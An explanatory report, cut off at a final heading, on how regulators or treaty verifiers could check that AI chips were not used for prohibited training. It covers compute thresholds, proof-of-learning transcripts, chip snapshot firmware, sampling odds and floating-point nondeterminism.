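# Verifying that computing hardware was not used for prohibited AI training without exposing code, data or users

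## What has to be verified, and what must stay secret?

In compute verification, an outside party checks what the operators of large computing facilities run on their machines. For artificial intelligence, this is still mostly at the research stage. Specialists in computer security, machine learning and arms control are working out how a government or an international body could enforce a rule against certain kinds of AI training, such as a ban on building models above a given size without approval. They concentrate on hardware because the largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, whereas data and algorithms fit on a disk and can be copied without trace.

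Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, framed the problem in a way that later work has mostly kept. A prover operates the hardware and must show that it complied with the rule to a verifier that does not take its word for it. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. The verifier may be a regulator facing a company, or one state facing another. Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. AI chips are also dual-use, and a forbidden run may differ from a permitted one only in its code and data.

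The verifier also has to confirm that prohibited training did not happen. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence. The machines that hold this evidence also hold information the prover has good reason to keep secret. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution based on the fact that computing power is finite. If the verifier knows how many chips there are, and permitted work accounts for nearly everything they could have done, little computing power remains for anything else.

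### Training, inference and the count of operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Language models handle text in fragments called tokens. Running a finished model is called inference. Each token goes through the weights once, in a forward pass, without changing them. Training also starts with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with the desired one. A backward pass calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser step uses the result to change the weights. A large training run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

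A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight and token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. That gives the usual estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula for large models of the common "dense" type in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act allows such models but attaches duties to them, including risk assessment and cybersecurity.

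Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. But the Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission also lets providers estimate the total from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at peak, half of that in use), the example comes to about five million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for six weeks.

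All of this relies on self-reporting. The provider estimates its training compute before the main run, tracks the total, and notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission still depends on providers for the compute figure, and a provider that wanted to hide a run would leave it out.

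### Where training ends

The textbook distinction is clean, and current practice blurs it in at least three places.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. It uses the same forward pass, backward pass and optimiser step as the original training, but repeats them far fewer times. Shavit concedes that monitoring data-centre chips cannot catch small cases, which fit on a few consumer graphics cards, so a rule needs a lower limit. The EU sets one for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

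In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, one. The student can need little compute because the teacher used a lot, yet the Commission does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. It does count the forward passes that produce private training text, including text the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count. This rule is sensible, but it means that whether a forward pass belongs to training depends on what somebody does with the text afterwards, which a verifier could not detect at the time with any sensor on the chip.

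Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because the chips can spend much of the training time doing the same work they would do for a paying customer. The model writes many attempts at a task (rollouts), a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser step makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model changes with every update, it must keep writing new attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary pre-training, where most of the compute goes into forward and backward passes over fixed data. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four chips, writing attempts took at least half of the training time once batches were large enough. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), where the model learned to act in a simulated household over many turns,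 it took about 95%. These are small set-ups, and the share varies with the task.

In RL post-training, weight updates can also account for most of the operations while taking less than half the time. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the total compute into rollouts (generating text), weight updates and the scoring model. The usual counts are two operations per weight for each token generated and six for each token trained on. Excluding scoring, updates therefore make up 6/8, or 75%, of the operations if the developer trains on every token. Generation can still take most of the hours, because a chip that produces text one token at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. If the developer trains on only one token in ten, the updates' share of operations falls to 0.6/2.6, or about 23%.

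The text a model generates during reinforcement learning, called rollouts, may itself be worth hiding. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the accumulated rollouts as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. An operator could therefore generate rollouts on machines declared for inference and do the much shorter work of updating the weights somewhere else. This matters because some proposed treaties restrict training above a threshold and leave inference unrestricted. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that such a treaty requires a way to tell the two apart on monitored hardware. No instrument will do so until the drafters decide whether generating rollouts counts as training or inference.

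### Four claims, and the problem of coverage

Suppose the drafters have settled the definition. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's task into four subgoals. The prover first declares, confidentially, which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then has to establish that:

- the declared work is what the prover claims it is (subgoal 1A);
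- that work obeys the rules (1B);
- the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale (2A);
- no hidden data centres exist that could do the forbidden work (2B).

If all four subgoals are met, no large violation can have taken place, where "large" means using thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller uses, partly because policing them would mean intruding on ordinary computers. A cheating prover needs only one gap and will pick the easiest, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Small violations under several subgoals could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each subgoal.

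Much of the technical literature deals with 1A, and it is easy to read too much into its results. A prover could supply flawless evidence for every run it declared, even a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true, and still have trained a forbidden model in the same hall the week before. To get coverage, the assurance that no undeclared work was done, the verifier also needs an independent measure of the total computation.

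The earlier example shows how much of a site's computing capacity the verifier must account for. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips and its declared work accounts for 90% of capacity. The remaining capacity, equal to 1,000 chips, could complete the run of 9 × 10^24 operations in about seven months. If the declared work accounts for 99%, the remaining 100 chips would need nearly six years. The verifier can therefore tolerate a small gap, provided that the prover has not padded the declarations, for example by declaring that a job needed ten hours when it needed eight and using the other two for something else. Compute accounting therefore depends on knowing how efficiently a given job should run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems. Subgoal 2B, the search for hidden chips, requires different methods, such as supply-chain records and intelligence.

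### What the prover wants to hide

Baker and colleagues propose that declarations include model weights, training code, training data and records of use. These make up most of what an AI developer owns, and each is sensitive for a different reason.

Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Architecture and code, including settings such as the learning rate, contain the know-how that lets one laboratory get more out of the same chips than another. Training data may contain licensed or personal material. Customers' activity (the questions they send and the answers they receive) belongs in large part to people who are not party to the dispute. The scale and timing of projects are easier to forget, because they leak through measurements that look harmless. A competitor can infer from a log of how many chips were busy, and when, that a big run has begun and roughly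 how big it is.

The secrets at stake and the ability to cheat depend on who the prover is. A cloud customer rents machines and wants to keep its code and data from both the cloud operator and the verifier. The operator may see that the machines are busy without knowing what they compute, so after a violation somebody must decide which of the two is to blame. A company that runs its own data centre wants to protect its trade secrets and owes its users confidentiality. A state has military and intelligence work to hide, perhaps including where its chips are. It also has the most means to cheat, so a method that is good enough for a cloud customer may not work against a state. Shavit wants a system that can withstand government hackers able to attack hardware, software and supply chains.

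Arms control has faced this tension before. Harack and colleagues attribute the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a formal verification protocol largely to the fear that inspectors would have to collect trade secrets from civilian biotechnology. They also argue that the degree of conflict between transparency and security can vary. A check that established compliance and revealed nothing else would create no conflict. Some secrets also matter less than their owners first think. Baker and colleagues note, for example, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

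### Committing now, checking a sample later

Most of the methods use a hash function to let the prover commit to its evidence now and reveal it later, if at all. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that give the same one. The prover hands over the string, called a commitment, and keeps the file. If the verifier later demands the file, anyone who has it can recompute the hash and check whether the prover changed it. If the content is easy to guess, the prover adds a secret random number before hashing, so that the verifier cannot identify the content by hashing guesses.

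A Merkle tree extends this to millions of records. The prover hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until only one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the prover to every record. To open one record out of a million, the prover supplies that record and the 20 neighbouring hashes along its path to the root (640 bytes of hashes), without opening the others.

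*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design based on commitments. Devices on the cables would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the verifier would hold only the hashes. The verifier could later select some of them and require the prover to send the original data to a sealed facility for examination. The design addresses subgoals 1A and 2A but not 1B or 2B. Commitments also prevent the prover only from changing a record afterwards, not from recording something false in the first place.

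Sampling deals with false records. Let p be the share of committed records that are false, and let the verifier draw k of them at random. One draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues consider a verifier that draws 3,200 records at random when 0.1% of records are false. The chance that every draw misses the false records is 0.999^3200, about 4%, so the verifier catches the prover about 96% of the time. For a given number of draws, this chance depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number, so sampling suits data centres that produce enormous quantities of records. If only 0.01% of records are false, 3,200 draws catch the prover about 27% of the time.

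The same arithmetic applies to machines. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, each of which keeps a log of its activity. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of 10,000 chips, inspectors who check 30 have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that was used, as long as the logs are accurate. Large violations are much easier to catch this way than small ones.

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict the draw and that the check detects every false record drawn. It also assumes that the check never flags an honest record, which real systems will struggle to achieve. If a check wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, 3,200 draws will produce at least one false alarm against a fully compliant prover, again about 96% of the time. Sampling also cannot detect work that never entered the records, which is the coverage problem discussed earlier.

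### How far along a method is

Claims about these methods range from sketches to measurements, so it helps to sort them by maturity.

At the first stage, a method is a design on paper. For example, Cankaya and colleagues specify the parts of their gateway device and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Methods tested only in simulation are also at this stage. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its detector on artificial power traces because real ones were not available.

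The second stage is a laboratory demonstration on real equipment under controlled conditions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current and used it to detect training disguised in five ways. The third stage is a trial on a working cluster, with real workloads and an operator who has other duties. The nearest precedent that Baker and colleagues cite is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit. The pilot used the protected computing features of existing chips, but it tested a model rather than checking a history of training.

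Routine use is the fourth stage, and a method can reach it for one purpose long before it does for another. Cloud companies already collect usage data for billing and fraud detection, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a partly working basis for monitoring. But billing systems were built to charge customers the right amount, not to withstand an operator who falsifies the records, let alone a state that does so.

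## Can a developer prove how a model was trained by keeping a record of the run?

During large training runs, developers already save regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given point, so that they can resume after a hardware failure. A developer that also keeps the code, the settings and the training data in the order of use has a training transcript. Anyone who holds the transcript can repeat parts of the run and check whether the results match the record. This serves what Baker and colleagues call subgoal 1A, showing that declared work is what the prover claims.

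### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out the basic procedure. During training, the prover logs:

- the weights after every k optimiser steps;
- which training examples went into each step;
- a hash of those examples;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the type of optimiser and the model's architecture.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes a time-stamped signature. It can keep the training data on its own systems until the verifier asks for some of it, because the verifier could use the hashes to detect whether the data had been swapped.

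The verifier first checks the starting weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, but a dishonest prover could start with somebody else's finished model and claim that its weights were random. A statistical test therefore compares the starting weights with the distribution they supposedly came from. In experiments with two image-recognition networks, the test detected training after an average of seven steps in one network and a single step in the other. If the run started from an existing model, the prover must supply a record for that model too.

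Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch (one pass through the training data) it picks the few largest moves, on the theory that a forger's errors show up most clearly there. It loads the checkpoint W_t at the start of a chosen stretch, repeats the k steps with the logged data and settings, and arrives at its own weights W′_{t+k}. The stretch passes if

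d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The verifier needs a tolerance because honest re-runs differ slightly in their rounding, and the differences build up from step to step.

The value of δ must be larger than the largest error that an honest re-run produces, but smaller than the distance between two models that independent developers trained on the same data. When Jia and colleagues repeated single training steps of the smaller network, the error was about 0.1% of that distance, but when they repeated the whole run of 200 epochs from the same starting weights, it was about 96%, so the result was hardly closer to the original than an unrelated model. A verifier therefore has to check the run one stretch at a time. Checkpoints saved about once per epoch still gave errors well below the limit, and many developers save that often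 anyway.

Jia and colleagues set six goals for a scheme of this type. An honest record should pass, and a forged one should fail. Checking should cost less than training and should work on different hardware. The method should suit many types of model, add little work to training and produce a compact record. Two of these goals amount to a condition on average costs:

cost of checking ≤ cost of honest training ≤ cost of forging a record.

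### Forged records, and why treaties are harder

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record by working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training, but their argument did not rule out other ways of cheating. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the field that later researchers constructed records that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

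A pass therefore shows only that the recorded checkpoints lie within δ of what the verifier calculated, on the stretches that the verifier chose. It does not show that anyone carried out the training in the log. The tolerance exists to excuse rounding errors, but a forger can use it too. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *OVIG* that a tolerance on weight distance also becomes more permissive as checkpoints move further apart. A prover that keeps few checkpoints to save storage thus weakens the test.

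Jia and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for ownership disputes and for owners who outsource training to other people's computers. In an ownership dispute, a thief who has stolen a finished model lacks the true training record, and forging one is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than training a model from scratch. Shavit points out that a treaty verifier faces a much stronger opponent. The prover did the training itself, so it has the true record, and it may be willing to use twice the compute of the original run to hide a violation.

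Re-execution tests whether a record is faithful, meaning that the declared steps lead to the declared weights. A treaty verifier also has the harder task of establishing that the record is unique, meaning that the prover could not have produced an equally valid record that looks more innocent. Shavit gives the example of a prover that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Each short run would pass re-execution and could stay below a compute threshold. A simple remedy in this case is to require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed.

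Baker and colleagues suggest three further constraints. The performance of successive checkpoints should improve with compute at roughly the usual rate for AI models. The code should have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training. Any model that serves customers on a large scale should have a declared training history.

According to Shavit, the verifier has one advantage, which is that the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. The verifier can keep some of those tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. This may deter a prover that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, but it does not prove how the model was trained.

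### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the stricter problem of proving which data produced a model. The scheme must work even against a dishonest developer with plenty of compute.

To make the record unique, they take two choices away from the prover: the starting weights and the order of the data. Before training, the prover hashes every item in its dataset, strings the hashes together, adds a small number r of its own choosing and hashes the result:

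s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the data items, and ∘ means joining end to end. The number r lets an honest developer try several runs on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore both the starting weights and the data order. If the prover later submits a cleaned-up dataset, the order derived from it will not match the checkpoints.

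To see whether the checkpoints match the order, the verifier uses a memorisation test. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. Models predict a text they have just trained on somewhat better than similar text they have never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the test calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d.

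If the record is true, M for each block of data should be highest at the checkpoint saved right after training on that block. The verifier can apply this test to every stretch of the run because it needs only forward passes on a small sample of the data.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, for which EleutherAI, the developer, had released the exact data order. The expected pattern appeared in both families. It was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. With 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the compute needed to re-execute suspicious stretches.

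They then tried the tests on several kinds of false record:

| False record | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together, with part of the second left out | Detects it: the model does not remember the earlier data | An unusually large jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Detects them | Re-execution |
| Declared data that the prover left out of training | Flags it and estimates how much could be missing | Re-execution |
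| Undeclared data throughout the run | Misses it | Re-execution of random stretches |
| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches | Misses it | None that is reliable |

The test cannot detect undeclared training data because the verifier has no copy of it to test. The scheme also misses very small changes to the weights, which a prover could use to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

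How much these gaps matter depends on the rule being enforced. A few thousand undeclared documents add little to the compute a training run uses, so a verifier enforcing a compute limit can tolerate them. A ban on training with particular data, such as instructions for cyberattacks, would be much easier to evade.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because the prover cannot commit beforehand to data that the model writes during the run. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude this type of training from their protocol. A prover could still log the rollouts as the model produces them and let the verifier repeat the weight updates, but this would restore only the test of faithfulness, and the record might not be unique. The exclusion matters more now than it did in 2023 because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models.

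### Tying the record to the chips

A transcript covers only the runs the prover discloses. Shavit's 2023 design is meant to force the prover to provide a transcript for every large run by making the chips keep traces.

The firmware, the low-level software built into each chip, briefly halts the chip at random moments and copies the weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only a piece of it. The prover stores the copy, and the firmware keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random because the prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy is made. In Shavit's calculations, the firmware copies each chip's weights once every ten days on average.

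Later, an inspector reads the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the prover must produce a transcript of a run that passes through the snapshotted weights, and the verifier tests the transcript with methods like those above. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so a match by chance is practically impossible. Once the transcript passes, the verifier can check the data, settings and total compute against the rules. Having no transcript is itself a sign of guilt.

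The inspector also needs to know which chips exist. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks who owns each chip from the factory onwards. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. The inspector checks a chip's serial number against the directory. The inspector also looks for tampering, because a prover with unlimited physical access can defeat the firmware's protections. Operators that do not want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips to a neutral site.

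The number of inspections follows from the sampling arithmetic, with an allowance for chips that took part in a run but happened to take no snapshot. Suppose a run needs H operations and lasts T days, and each chip performs a operations per day. The prover then needs at least H/(aT) of the C chips in existence. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, it has at least one from the run with probability 1 − e^(−fT). The share of all chips that carry evidence is therefore

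q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)),

and to find one with probability p, inspectors must examine ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) chips in every period of T days.

Shavit applies this to detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, assuming the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A prover that finished the run in 30 days would need about 1,300 chips, and 95% of those would hold a snapshot. About one chip in 8,000 worldwide would therefore hold a snapshot from the run, so a 90% chance of detection would require some 19,000 inspections every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

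That is a small bureaucracy for a global treaty, though the figure depends on its assumptions. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the legal threshold don't show a violation, so the guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the threshold, unless inspectors set their target at half the threshold and take more samples. Faster chips also increase the workload because a violator needs fewer of them. For a single prover with 100,000 H100s, 771 inspections a year would be enough.

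Shavit leaves several problems open. The chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features. The design also depends on a reliable test for transcripts, which did not exist when Shavit wrote.

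### Newer schemes

Two schemes from 2026 have been tested on language models. Su and colleagues consider a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune an open model. A committee repeats random stretches of the run and compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient lists how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. The committee looks at the whole spread of differences between two gradients, because an average could hide large differences in a few places. To decide how much difference to allow, Su and colleagues ran the same steps on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD.

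In tests on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and three smaller models, the scheme detected every skipped batch, outdated update, undeclared drop in numerical precision and altered input in the stretches it examined. In a projected fine-tuning run of a million steps, which changed 25 million of Qwen's parameters, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. Checking 5% of the stretches, 25 in all, raised the total computation by 14.3%.

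The committee would sometimes have rejected honest work. The worst rate was 1.1% of honest stretches, after calibration on a different dataset. At that rate, if such failures are independent, an honest provider facing 25 checks would be wrongly accused about one time in four. The scheme also relies on a deposit that the provider forfeits if it fails verification. For this run the deposit would be about $490, which may be enough to keep a cloud company honest but would not deter a government.

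*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what a treaty needs because its method doesn't require an archive of checkpoints. A program running alongside training computes a short fingerprint of the weights after every update and adds it to a signed chain, together with fingerprints of the data and the optimiser's internal state. The state at the end of each update must match the state at the start of the next. The program also immediately repeats a random 1% of updates on the trainer's own chips, while everything it needs is still in memory.

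In tests with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. The program reliably detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model. Liu and Sharma ran Choi and colleagues' memorisation test for comparison and confirmed that it is unreliable for added data. If 1% of updates are repeated, a prover that falsifies 300 updates has a 95% chance of being caught, but one that falsifies ten has only about a 10% chance.

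The resulting certificate does not disclose how the developer trained the model. But the checking program runs on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. They protect the program by scrambling its code. This is a reasonable defence in the case they have in mind, a researcher who wants a better place on a leaderboard, but a weak one against a state's hackers. Their more secure alternative replaces the scrambled code with a cryptographic proof, but it is slower.

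Judging a run by its statistics, such as the size of each update, would take even less computation because the verifier would not re-execute any of the training. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, which are tiny by current standards. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish entirely fabricated runs from honest ones, but repeating random stretches of the training could. In their scheme, the prover commits to its checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches the verifier will repeat. The original proof-of-learning lacked this protection because it selected the largest updates, which a prover can identify for itself.

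### What a large run would cost

No one has published what it would take to check a frontier training run, but the quantities are easy to estimate. Training the model from the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes about five million chip-hours, or 5,000 H100s for six weeks. If each optimiser step processes 15 million tokens, the run has a million steps. If each checkpoint stores three four-byte numbers per parameter (the weight and two values that common optimisers need in order to resume), one checkpoint takes up 1.2 terabytes.

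The verifier must repeat about 300 stretches to have a 95% chance of catching a prover that has falsified 1% of all the stretches.

| Steps between checkpoints | Number of checkpoints | Storage | Compute to repeat 300 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 petabytes | 30% of the run (1.5 million chip-hours) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 12 petabytes | 3% (150,000 chip-hours) |
| 10 | 100,000 | 120 petabytes | 0.3% (15,000 chip-hours) |

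Storing ten times as many checkpoints makes each stretch between them ten times shorter, so repeating a stretch takes a tenth of the compute. The training data need little storage by comparison, about 60 terabytes if each token takes four bytes. The middle row looks like a sensible compromise. A checking facility with 500 chips could do the work in under two weeks.

A verifier that only enforces a compute limit can check less of the record, because the prover would have to falsify a large part of it to hide much training. If a tenth of the stretches are false, about 30 checks are enough. With 1,000 checkpoints, that takes 3% of the original compute and 1.2 petabytes of storage. Shavit considers an overhead of about 1% much easier for developers to accept than one of 20%, so this method's overhead is unlikely to prevent its use.

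Developers could also delete most of the archive as they go. Nguyen and colleagues draw the stretches of training to be checked after each epoch and let the prover discard the rest, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A treaty verifier might not want this, because the deleted records would be unavailable if a snapshot from a chip looked suspicious months later or somebody discovered a new way to forge records.

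### What the record gives away

A transcript contains the weights, data and code. The encryption in proof-of-learning prevents outsiders from reading the log, but the verifier can still read it. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep this information secret, and Su and colleagues' scheme offers no privacy during an audit.

Checking only a small sample of the run does not do much to protect the model or the data. To repeat even one stretch of training, the verifier needs a complete checkpoint, and a checkpoint from near the end of the run is practically the finished model. The data can also leak quickly if the developer trains on them many times. A verifier that repeats a new random 1% of each epoch will have seen about 87% of the dataset after 200 epochs. For a language model that goes through its data once, the verifier would see 1%.

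Both sides must therefore trust whoever holds the evidence during the check. Shavit proposes a sealed computing cluster. The full transcript enters the cluster for the test and does not leave, and the verifier normally receives only hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states.

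By the end of 2026, checking transcripts by re-execution had reached the second stage of maturity, laboratory demonstration. The largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests had two billion parameters and ran on two chips, far short of 100 billion parameters on 5,000 chips. Shavit's snapshot firmware is still only a design, and Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research and development. Companies could start keeping transcripts of their large runs and publishing the hashes right away, as Shavit suggests. This requires no new hardware and reveals very little. A hash published after training cannot show that the record existed during the run, so every large run that finishes without a published hash is harder to verify.

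## Why do honest re-runs of the same computation disagree, and does it matter?

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

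AI chips use binary floating-point numbers, and rounding can make their sum depend on the order of addition. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 with 32 bits per number, then rounding the sum to 16 bits. One order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375. The true sum is almost exactly halfway between the two, so a tiny error in the 32-bit result decides which way it rounds.

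### What changes the order

A chip splits a large matrix multiplication among thousands of threads, which run in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Types of chip also differ in how many computing units and how much fast memory they have, so the software divides the work differently on each. When many chips train one model together, they add up their partial results over the network, and the communication software may choose the order. In inference, a server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server does the calculation. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy.

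These effects are easy to observe. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its most likely next token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a milder case, in which 16 of 20 repeated inferences with a fixed model and input matched token for token.

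### How small differences grow

In training, each optimiser step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference in the weights changes the next gradient, which changes the weights again. If each step enlarged an existing difference by 0.1%, 10,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

Srivastava and colleagues used three types of Nvidia chip to train an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters and to fine-tune GPT-2. They kept the software version and random seed the same and switched on the software's deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of chip matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on. The resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree on individual inputs.

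Because of this drift, proof-of-learning has to compare weights within a tolerance instead of comparing hashes, which change completely if a single bit differs. The tolerance makes forgery easier, and a prover that can fake a declared run with little compute can use its chips for an undeclared one. The prover could also hide data in the tolerance, up to 12.5 gigabytes per checkpoint if the verifier ignores the last bit of every weight in a model with 100 billion parameters.

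### Making two runs match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues reduce disagreement between chips by calculating with 64 bits and rounding to 32 after each layer of the network. The rounding removes most differences because they are in the digits it discards. It fails when a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the auditor copies it where the two chips would otherwise disagree.

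With this method, all pairs of the three chip types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, while saving the weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step. But each step processed only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 petabytes of logs, even if the model were no larger than GPT-2. The trainer might avoid storing all this by regenerating the log for the parts of the run being audited.

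The log also lets the trainer cheat slightly. If the trainer knows which chip the auditor will use and finds n values that could round either way, it can choose among up to 2^n slightly different models. All of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what else the trainer could achieve.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead fix the order of the additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. Their software library, RepOps, lets a chip calculate different entries in parallel but always adds up the terms of one entry in the same order. Different types of chip then give identical results, at a considerable cost in speed:

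| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| The same | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

Verde uses exact matching to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they disagree, then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation whose outputs differ. The referee repeats only that operation to see who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

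For a treaty, this arrangement would double the computation and give a second party all the code and data. RepOps on its own would be more useful, because it would let a verifier repeat sampled parts of the computation on a different type of chip from the prover's. But so far it supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, while large models train on thousands of chips, mostly with 16-bit numbers.

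### Cheaper if both sides use the same chips

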